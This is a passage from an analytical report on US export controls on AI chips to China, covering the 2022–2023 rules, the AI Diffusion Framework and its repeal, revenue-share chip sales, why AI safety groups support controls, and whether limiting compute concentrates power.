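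The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described the 2022 controls as consistent with Sullivan's policy and denied that they were "protective trade measures". That denial is hard to assess because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the bureau its powers, states that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Under the act, protecting an industrial lead is therefore a security purpose.

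The items covered give firmer evidence. The 2022 rule applied to every buyer in China, so a hospital needed the same licence as a missile laboratory. BIS justified this by China's "military-civil fusion" policy, which removes barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces and makes it hard to tell who will use a chip. One member of the public objected that China's weapons mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded this might be true of some weapons, but said hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design nuclear weapons need advanced chips.

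The controls spared much of what a government trying to damage China's economy would have targeted. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not intend them to affect older types of chip or telecoms equipment. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that that year's revision of the controls exempted chips for consumer products.

The same revision restricted chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. That rule covered only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. In 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition and added a limit on "performance density", a chip's processing power relative to its size. Officials said the new limit would cover both chips, according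 to Export Compliance Daily.

BIS also rejected complaints that it had given companies too little time to adjust. It argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and machines. One would expect this response from officials who wanted to keep chips from China, but not from officials who mainly wanted to help American chipmakers.

### The Diffusion Framework and its repeal

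In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Under the AI Diffusion Framework, which the report has so far called the AI Diffusion Rule, a country's access depended on which of three groups it was in. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the quantities, and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarized the groups:

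| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Japan and South Korea | No limit |
| Most other countries | About 120 | 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if the government signed a security agreement with Washington |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Barred |

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards a country's limit. A company from the middle group that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.

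Harithas (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, observed that a simple restriction on China had become a system of rules on who could import chips, how many, where they could use them and how they had to guard them. The stated dangers had also broadened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks. These warnings are much closer to the non-proliferation argument than anything in the 2022 rule.

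The limits only partly fit these dangers. Smugglers move chips through third countries, which is a reason to watch large orders there. But the middle group included Switzerland and Poland, which were unlikely to pass chips to Beijing or build weapons for terrorists. The framework also restricted transfers of the weights of advanced closed models but not of open-weight models, although criminals can get open models far more easily. BIS had a legal reason to exempt open models, since export controls generally don't cover published information.

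The White House said openly that it also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and frontier training to stay "at home". A cloud company from the United States or a close ally could earn a trusted status that let it place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in other countries. For a company with two million chips, that is 140,000, nearly three times the ordinary limit for a whole country. A government in the middle group that wanted a large cluster would often have found it easiest to rent one from an American company. Renting would have left the chips under the supervision of a company that Washington could regulate and brought that company customers.

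The framework did little for Nvidia, which opposed it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries. Kharon, a firm that analyses sanctions and trade risks, noted that these reasons matched the industry's criticisms.

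Nobody claimed that the danger had passed, and on the same day BIS published new guidance on preventing diversion and warned about using American chips to train Chinese models. The rule changed although the danger had not, but this is weak evidence of a commercial motive because a new government may judge the same risks and costs differently. The announcement's closing promise to "maintain global AI dominance" is more revealing, and the White House's *AI Action Plan* describes a race whose winner will set global standards and gain both economic and security benefits.

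### A share of the revenue

The Trump administration had meanwhile tightened the controls on China. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed mainly for the Chinese market, now needed a licence. According to Nvidia (2025), the government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

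In July the administration changed its mind about the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had included the chip in a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also argued on security grounds that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Fortune (2025) reported that by August, Nvidia and AMD could sell to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China.

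A payment to the Treasury could slow a buyer down only by raising the price, since it doesn't make a chip any less useful in a supercomputer. If Nvidia passed on the whole 15%, its price would rise by about 18%. Roodman estimated a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of running AI. At that rate, an 18% increase in computing costs would set a Chinese company back by about 23 days, and by less in practice, since chips are only part of the cost.

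The arrangement was also legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. The government never published a regulation setting out the 15% share, and Nvidia warned investors in a filing that paying it might lead to lawsuits, according to Fortune. The filing described the share as an "expectation" that officials had expressed, Capital Brief reported.

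In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25%, collected through an import tariff. According to Nvidia's annual report, the chips must enter the United States for inspection on their way to China, and they incur the tariff on entering the United States. By the same calculation as before, a 25% price rise would delay the buyer by about a month.

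The danger had not shrunk between April and December. The administration had restricted the H20 because it might end up in a supercomputer, and eight months later it agreed to sell the H200, which is more than six times as powerful on the measure BIS uses (about 15,800, compared with 2,400 for the H20). Its defenders can say that the sale still left China a generation behind, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips had superseded the H200. That is a coherent policy, and the one Sullivan abandoned in 2022, but it can't explain the H20 restriction, because Blackwell chips were already in full production that spring.

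These two deals are the best evidence that commercial gain and bargaining can outweigh the security reasons for a control. Washington's suspension of the affiliates rule in autumn 2025 is a less clear case. It was partly a way to get rare earths, which American companies use in missiles and fighter jets as well as cars, so Washington may have exchanged one security interest for another.

The Treasury has earned very little so far. Nvidia had thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in a single quarter, which would have given the government $300 million to $750 million. It sold about $60 million worth under the licences, and the government's 15% share of that comes to about $9 million. When Nvidia published its annual report in early 2026, it had no revenue from licensed H200s.

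### Who gained and who lost

The April 2025 decision cost Nvidia billions of dollars. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter, or 15% of what it would otherwise have sold.

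A year later, losing the Chinese market mattered much less to Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) reported that revenue in the first half of its financial year had nearly doubled, to $177.8 billion, while the share from customers headquartered in China had fallen from 15% to 7%. In August 2026 it forecast sales of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing in China. Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, so it could generally sell the chips meant for China to other customers. The H20s were an exception because few other customers wanted them.

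The controls cost American companies little while chips are scarce, which weakens the argument that such a costly policy must be about security. But BIS could not have counted on scarcity in October 2022, when ChatGPT did not yet exist and few people expected demand for AI chips to grow so fast. The first controls therefore looked expensive when officials chose them, and that expected cost is what matters for judging their motives.

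The gain to American AI developers and cloud companies is harder to measure. Feith argued to senators that selling chips to China would help Chinese companies train better models, build stronger cloud services and export both, so American companies as a whole might lose more than Nvidia gained. Nvidia's expected loss of $8 billion a quarter comes to $32 billion a year. If American AI and cloud companies sold $400 billion of services a year (an invented figure), weaker Chinese competition would have to raise their sales by 8% to offset that loss. An increase that large is conceivable in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, where companies from both countries compete, but much less likely in the American market, where Chinese cloud companies sell little.

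Companies have lobbied both for and against chip controls. BIS received 43 relevant comments on its first chip rule. Some warned that the controls would help Chinese suppliers and reduce the Chinese revenue that American companies spend on research, while others supported the controls on security or human rights grounds. Nvidia has since asked permission to sell China a modified Blackwell chip, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, argued that American technology could become the world's standard if the company were free to compete. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, has campaigned for tighter controls.

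Neither side has consistently won. Nvidia got what it wanted on the Diffusion Framework and, eventually, on the H20 and H200. It failed to prevent the October 2023 revision, and it still can't sell Blackwells to China.

### The charge and the reply

Critics can make a strong case from official documents that commerce drove the controls. The law defines technological leadership as part of national security, so officials can call almost any commercial advantage a security interest. Sullivan set out to maximize a lead instead of countering a particular threat. BIS wrote in 2023 that the best policy combines restrictions on China with support for American and allied industry, and Congress had just set aside $52 billion for that industry. The Diffusion Framework limited friendly countries' access to chips while steering their business towards trusted American cloud companies. Then the government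 asked Nvidia for 15% of the revenue and let it sell chips that officials had recently called dangerous. The payment did nothing to reduce any danger the chips posed, and if they posed none, the government should never have restricted them.

Supporters reasonably reply that a revenue share explains why Washington loosened the controls, but not why it imposed them. The government earned nothing when the Trump administration blocked the H20 or when the Biden administration banned the A800 and H800, and both decisions directly hurt Nvidia, the most important American chip company. If commerce had been the main motive from the start, the sales should have come first. The 2025 reversal looks more like a security policy giving way to commercial pressure than a policy that was commercial all along.

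They can also argue that the two motives can't be separated. The same chips train models for banks and for air forces, and a country with a larger AI industry can pay for more of both. An official who wants to limit China's military AI will therefore also limit its commercial AI, even without wanting to. This argument is partly persuasive, but it would justify restricting almost any valuable technology, from machine tools to medical research. Anyone who defends a restriction on security grounds needs to explain why that particular item is dangerous enough to restrict.

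Fear of China's armed forces explains the rules of 2022 and 2023 better than commerce does. The rules covered mostly relevant items, hurt American sellers and became stricter when Nvidia found a way around them. Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead, however, went beyond that fear. The Diffusion Framework mixed security with market-building so thoroughly that the officials who wrote it may not have distinguished the two. Money and bargaining better explain the chip sales of 2025.

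### Why the motive still matters

A mixed motive doesn't refute a safety argument. If a shortage of chips delays a dangerous capability, it does so whatever officials intended. Someone who thinks the controls make the world safer can welcome them even if some supporters only want to sell more cloud services.

The motive does help to predict how long the controls will last. Suppose a government keeps a control as long as

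s + c > p,

where s is the security benefit it sees, c is the commercial gain from keeping the control (negative if there is a loss), and p is what it could get for lifting it. If s is 10 and c is 3, it will refuse any offer below 13. If c falls to −3 because exporters are losing sales, it will accept any offer above 7. The danger is the same in both cases.

This suggests that the controls most at risk are those on chips just below the best and those on China. Officials see less danger in the slightly weaker chips, so they allow those to be sold first, as they did with the H20 and H200. China has more to offer in return than any other target of the controls, because it can supply rare earths, buy American coal and cut tariffs. Three million H200s, the number McGuire considered, would bring the Treasury $22.5 billion at an assumed price of $30,000 each. A terrorist group or a small pariah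 state can offer nothing comparable, so the case for keeping chips from them depends less on Washington's motives than the case for holding China back does.

A temporary lapse can also do lasting damage. Washington can cancel a licence, but it can't recall chips that have reached China, and they will keep working for years. This weakens the slack argument most, because that argument depends on a lead that lasts until the dangerous period, and a few months of sales at the wrong time could use up much of it. The Dutch and Japanese governments will also find it harder to tell their own companies to give up Chinese customers for the sake of security while the United States collects a quarter of the price of each H200 sold to China.

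One remedy is to take the decision away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills that Feith urged senators to pass, would write limits on the most capable chips into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and certify certain facts before approving sensitive sales. These rules would make it harder for a president to loosen the controls in exchange for revenue or soybean purchases. They would also make it harder to offer China chips in return for limits on training, the one trade that people worried about an AI race might want a president to make.

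## Why do AI safety organisations back chip controls?

Many of those who warn about an AI race also want to keep advanced chips from China, even though a worldwide slowdown would need China's agreement. They include safety researchers, security analysts and one leading AI company, and they have different goals.

| Organisation | Type | What it wants | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety (Dan Hendrycks) | Safety non-profit | Track chips and stop smuggling, without trying to shut China out of the frontier | Keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and pariah states |
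| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Safety non-profit | Refuse chips to states outside a treaty that China helps to found | Prevent superintelligence |
| Center for a New American Security | Security think tank | Keep the largest clusters in the United States and its closest allies | American security and leadership |
| Anthropic | AI developer | Tighter controls on chips, chipmaking tools, rented compute and models | Keep democracies ahead, with some time for safety |

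Two smaller groups also support controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed location checks to catch chip smugglers, and Americans for Responsible Innovation backed a bill to give American buyers priority for scarce chips.

Security analysts' case for chip controls doesn't depend on AI escaping human control. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* cites procurement records in which The Wall Street Journal found that China's top nuclear weapons institute had repeatedly bought American graphics chips. Tang and Tran (2026) criticized H200 sales to China in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. They argued that the chips would help Chinese companies train frontier models without slowing China's effort to replace American technology.

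Anthropic has made some of the most detailed proposals. In March 2025 it asked the White House to restrict the H20. It also wanted other countries to sign security agreements with Washington before hosting certain data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls Conditions for Overseas* (2025). Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) called the controls essential for "national security and economic prosperity".

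### The people and the money

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the October 2022 controls to a few officials who had overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, now Anthropic's head of national security.

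CSET and RAND both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks and is backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also helped to fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its own former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in an article criticizing the race narrative, so its grantees evidently don't have to support that narrative.

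In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, worries that many people with the expertise to challenge Anthropic now work there or hope to. Several of them shaped AI policy under President Biden. But Chhabra supported chip controls in government before he joined Anthropic, so the company may have hired people who already agreed with it.

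### Amodei's answer

In February 2025, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Dario Amodei how someone who had warned about an AI race came to support export controls. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He argued that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety, and that export controls could widen that lead without speeding up American development.

Amodei thought the United States could hope for a lead of two years at most, and that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years. That was soon enough to worry Nvidia, but he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest.

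He was more doubtful about an agreement with China. He said treaties might make things 10% safer, and that governments should take that 10%. But nobody yet had evidence of danger strong enough to make two rival powers stop, and he told advocates of a pause that their first task should be to produce that evidence. This explains how he could call for pacing in September 2026, after that year's events had changed his mind about speed, but not why he would keep the chip controls out of any bargain.

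Amodei also said that Chinese users should share in AI's benefits. American companies could, for example, let them use models over the internet to develop cancer drugs while blocking weapons research. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* quoted a similar promise from his January 2025 essay and objected that American AI companies were also selling to the military. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and in September 2025 it extended this restriction to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by China-based entities.

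By January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had hardened his language, saying at Davos that selling H200s to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). The comparison fits the case for keeping chips from small pariah states better than the case for keeping them from China, which could already train models only months behind the frontier.

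### Tegmark's "suicide race"

In an October 2024 essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei described an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly, deny chips to adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He credited the idea to a RAND draft. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, has attacked this strategy.

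In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) called a race between the US and China to build human-level AI a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but both sides lose if either builds an AI that matches humans at all mental work and nobody can control it. Tegmark expected companies to build such an AI before they could control it, and he thought an American sprint would provoke a Chinese one.

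Amodei's argument for an entente depends on how likely developers are to lose control of the AI they build. Suppose the entente raises the chance that the United States builds a powerful AI system first from 40% to 80%. If developers lose control 10% of the time, the strategy makes a controlled American system 36 percentage points more likely. If they lose control 90% of the time, it adds only 4 points. This calculation leaves out any safety work that a longer lead allows, which is a large part of why Amodei wants one.

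Tegmark objected more to the plan to develop AI quickly than to chip controls. A government could refuse to sell chips to China and still slow down its own companies. He proposed instead that each country set safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and forbid general systems until developers could show that they can control them. The United States and China would then press the rest of the world to follow. In a later post, he wrote that the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to "race to superintelligence safely".

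PauseAI also wants China to sign a treaty for an international pause, a request quoted in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could use chip controls to enforce such a treaty, but neither needs China to be far behind in AI.

### Did safety groups adopt hawkish language to gain influence?

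Critics say that safety advocates learned to talk about beating China because it worked in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people there can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on the goal of the controls. She thought one reason was that "China bad" was among the few things people could agree on.

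Chhabra recalled in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that officials in 2022 were thinking a great deal about language models, but that people found it easiest to understand that the chips could help design nuclear weapons. He added that weapons designers need too few chips for export controls to affect them much. The public case for the controls therefore emphasized a danger that the controls could do little to reduce.

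Anthropic's arguments also vary with the audience. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that loosening the controls could be as great a mistake as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. He recommended strict limits on chips, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, and restrictions on Chinese companies' access to rented compute and frontier models. He raised the danger of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes mainly when proposing voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. He did not suggest using any of the American lead to slow down, although Amodei had made that central to his answer ten months earlier.

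Some people in the movement dislike this style of argument. In May 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* that if a government puts winning the race first, it should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that this was "a surprisingly common mistake from the AI safety community". Mowshowitz was pointing out an inconsistency in the government's position, which is not the same as endorsing a race, but readers can easily forget that such an argument is conditional.

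Alexander also based an argument on the race with China. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes his claim that safety rules would add 1% to 2% to training costs, while changes to export controls could cut the American advantage in compute from 30-fold to 1.7-fold. On those numbers, anyone who opposes safety laws for fear of China should oppose chip sales much more strongly.

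Opponents of chip controls also argued in terms of winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant the world running on American technology, and he preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A politician who supports the controls only to win could stop supporting them if he changes his mind about what winning requires.

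Supporters make a good practical argument that chip controls could pass when most other safety measures could not. Chhabra noted that the controls had strong bipartisan support. Chatham House reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export control bills in April 2026, while the United States still had no federal law on frontier safety. Safety groups with limited influence could reasonably support a measure that also appealed to people with other motives, and they have built coalitions on that basis. FAR.AI's page on its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* describes a conference on subjects including chip controls that FAR.AI held with the Center for a New American Security, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation.

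Some of these people believed the argument themselves. Amodei has written at length about his fear of AI-powered dictatorship, and someone can believe both that a race is dangerous and that losing it to an authoritarian government would be worse. The bipartisan support is also weaker than it looks, because the White House allowed the H200 sales despite it.

### Did they give up the trust a pause would need?

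Zilan Qian argued in a 2026 essay that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety" because the label makes it harder to work with Chinese researchers on other safety problems. A reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, agreed that Americans are foolish to expect Chinese researchers to help with a policy that divides the world into winners and losers. It added that people who agree that few should control powerful AI may still disagree about who those few should be.

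But he thought controls and cooperation could coexist if different institutions handled them. RAND can study export controls while METR and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers. Engagement on safety frameworks had already achieved some success while the controls were in force, and he expected Chinese companies to take precautions for their own reasons. He also conceded that holding back Chinese frontier models obstructs cooperation unnecessarily, and suggested denying chips to China while letting Chinese companies rent plenty of compute. The November 2026 rule restricts that option.

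Chinese scholars tend to see the security case as a way of holding China back. Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, wrote that Washington increasingly treats Chinese AI as a security problem, whether or not the evidence supports its beliefs. According to a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, Chinese researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on frontier safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, so the difficulty had shifted from getting China to take the risks seriously to persuading Chinese officials that "AI safety" is not another name for containment.

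After Washington allowed sales of H200 chips to China, members of the effective altruism movement, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety work, disagreed over whether to welcome the decision. Those who welcomed it thought the United States already had plenty of leverage over China and that trust was scarcer. They wanted Washington to offer an international agreement first and impose controls only if Beijing refused. They also feared a larger lead would make the United States less willing to accept equal limits, because it would have more to give up.

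Defenders of the controls argued that they provided leverage. They added that the United States had already damaged trust by restricting chips since 2022, and that selling them now wouldn't repair it. Their opponents replied that ending a hostile act restores some trust, though not as much as never committing it would have preserved.

This disagreement is partly about probabilities. Suppose an agreed pause is worth 100, a race in which China has few chips is worth 50, and an equal race is worth 40. Suppose also that the controls halve the chance of a pause.

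- If that chance would otherwise be 10%, the controls raise the expected value from 46 to 52.5.
- If it would be 40%, they lower the expected value from 64 to 60.

With these invented values, the controls are worthwhile if the chance of a pause without them is below about 29%. Someone who thinks the controls don't reduce the chance of a pause should support them whatever that chance is, and someone who thinks an equal race is no more dangerous than an unequal one should always oppose them.

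Beijing held up purchases of H200 chips, which supports the claim that loosening controls earns little goodwill. That claim justifies keeping existing rules but not adding new ones. China's commerce ministry protested again over the remote-access rule of November 2026, so each additional restriction can damage relations further.

Ding doubts Anthropic's claim that a large American lead would help safety talks with China. He also questions whether the lead would make AI safer, but the passage he quotes from Armstrong and colleagues is about the number of teams in a race, not the size of the lead. His stronger argument is that tighter chip controls could make China less willing to accept verification devices built into chips, which a future agreement might need. He accepts that the controls may still be justified but thinks Anthropic should acknowledge this drawback.

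### What Anthropic stands to gain

Chinese commentators often attribute Anthropic's position to its business interests. Liang and Hu (2026, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*) wrote in a state newspaper that the company wanted to belittle its Chinese rivals, use Washington to weaken them and sell more abroad. They cited an estimate that generating 50 million tokens with Anthropic's models costs two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. Prices that high would give Anthropic good reason to fear cheaper competitors. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, the Chinese technology site 36Kr described Anthropic's accusations of distillation as a lobbying document.

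The company could also gain as a buyer of the scarce chips that Nvidia can't sell to China.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) raises a similar suspicion about Anthropic's safety advocacy in general. On 1 June 2026, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion, the company filed confidentially to go public. Three days later it called on AI laboratories to consider a coordinated slowdown or pause. David Sacks accused it of seeking government intervention to protect its position, and Sam Altman had earlier complained of "fear-based marketing". These complaints are about the pause and safety regulation, not chip controls, but they rest on the same suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

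Other companies' behaviour is evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because it shows that having Chinese rivals doesn't by itself lead a company to campaign for chip controls. Meta and Microsoft also compete with Chinese AI developers, yet a trade association that represents them and Amazon has opposed stronger controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that Anthropic's position differed from Microsoft's and Nvidia's. The comparison isn't exact, because the other companies also have interests such as selling chips or cloud services abroad.

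Anthropic has also taken some commercial risks. eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) pointed out that Amodei condemned Nvidia's sales to China two months after Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Chhabra told senators that barring Chinese-owned companies from Anthropic's models put national security ahead of near-term profit. The company probably did give up sales, although the ban also makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy the models. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. A loss that large would be a reason to doubt the view of Fudan's researchers that the dispute is part of the company's brand-building.

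The timing also counts against a purely commercial motive. Amodei argued for denying chips to adversaries in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek-R1 made a Chinese model look like a serious competitor, though he has said that Anthropic was already watching DeepSeek. Since then, the policy has suited both his commercial interest and his stated beliefs, so his support for it can't show which matters more to him. His position on a deal to sell China chips in exchange for verified limits on training in both countries would be better evidence, because such a deal would strengthen Anthropic's rivals and restrain Anthropic too.

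## Does keeping compute in few states concentrate power?

Advanced AI could give whoever controls it military, economic and political power. Whoever controls the chips gains much of that power, because nobody can train or run frontier models without them. A policy that leaves fewer people in control of compute therefore leaves fewer people able to resist anyone who abuses that power. This would be a danger even if everyone who supports chip controls had good motives.

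*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that automated armies could make coups easier, and that a country or company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by seizing unexploited sources of power. In the extreme, one country, company or even person could hold almost all the power in the world. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration isn't a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the powerful would do harm and why nobody could correct them.

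Some states can gain power over others, companies can gain power over governments, and a few people can gain power inside a company. Export controls directly change only the balance between states. A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China may send those chips to Microsoft instead of Alibaba, but it doesn't change who holds voting power at Anthropic. The ban does make Anthropic's internal rules more important, because it leaves the company with fewer serious competitors.

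### One project for the whole West

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, analysed a more drastic step than chip controls. Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether the West should merge all its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can.

A merger would end most racing between Western companies. But regulation could also reduce that racing, and competition has some benefits for safety, since companies scrutinize their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead over China, but in response China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan. It would also be politically difficult to pause a project founded to beat China, however far ahead it was.

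A single project would have more money to defend fewer security systems. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large one might have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China.

Forethought thinks the clearest harm from having a single project is to the balance of power. Without rivals, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, and the project wouldn't have to compete to sell the best models to the rest of the world. It would also become closely tied to the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. The government could require the project to let other companies sell access to its models, but this would be less reliable than competition between projects because the government could later drop the requirement.

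Forethought called the question very unclear, but its best guess was that a merger would probably do more harm than good by concentrating power. It said it might be wrong if several companies proved impossible to secure or regulate, or if AI itself posed a greater danger than concentrated power. It put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. It also thought that the number of projects mattered less than whether either arrangement was done well or badly.

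### From one project to one bloc

Much of Forethought's argument about power doesn't apply to an allied bloc, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would still be competing. The bloc would also lack the main benefit of a merger, since the companies would keep racing one another. Each company would also still have to defend its own systems.

China has similar reasons to speed up its AI development and steal secrets whether a bloc or a single project shuts it out. Politicians who defend the bloc as a way to beat China will find it just as awkward to slow down. Other countries would also depend on promises of access that the bloc's governments could break.

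Some governments in a bloc have jurisdiction over factories or machines that the United States needs, which is a safeguard that a single American-led project might lack. A Dutch government alarmed by American conduct could, in principle, hold back ASML's lithography machines. That would slow the production of new chips but leave those already in American data centres running. Washington can also retaliate, since ASML and its customers depend on American technology.

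### Countries without frontier developers

All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models come from the United States or China, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Every other country depends on foreign companies and governments for access to the best models. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off this access within days.

A producing state can also restore access selectively. Woodward and Rogoyski expect producing states to ask for something in return, such as limits on technological cooperation with China. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted such terms. A country that builds its own data centres may gain little independence. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by CNAS have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

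Much of this dependence has causes other than export controls. The AI Diffusion Framework would have let Britain import unlimited chips, yet no British-owned company trains frontier models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so most countries would be unable to keep up even if the United States repealed all its chip controls.

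The controls can still deepen the dependence by weakening the main alternative to American suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. At present the second supplier would usually be Chinese, as are many of the best open models. If the controls push Chinese developers far behind, Indonesia or Brazil will have a worse model to fall back on in a dispute with the United States.

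### Could a bloc outgrow everyone else?

Dependence would become much harder to escape if AI made the leaders' economies grow ever faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a simple formula for this:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. The reasoning is that AI able to do all kinds of work would let a country turn its output into more labour, which would produce still more output.

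If a bloc produces 60 units a year, the rest of the world produces 40, and k is 0.001, the bloc starts with 6% annual growth and the rest of the world with 4%.

| Year | Bloc's output | Everyone else's output | Bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

If the bloc and the rest of the world grew at the same ordinary rate, the bloc's share would stay at 60%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so they could start from a similar position.

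The formula gives infinite output before year 17, so it can't describe a real economy for long. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. Its main reservation is that laggards can copy what leaders invent. For example, American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build new robots, leaving the robots and much of the know-how in Germany. RAND describes the same disagreement between people who expect rivals to erode an early lead in AGI and people who think the leader could entrench itself permanently.

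A country would need a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought thinks such an effort would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Current controls fall well short of that. They delay rivals by months, and American companies still sell AI services to most of the world.

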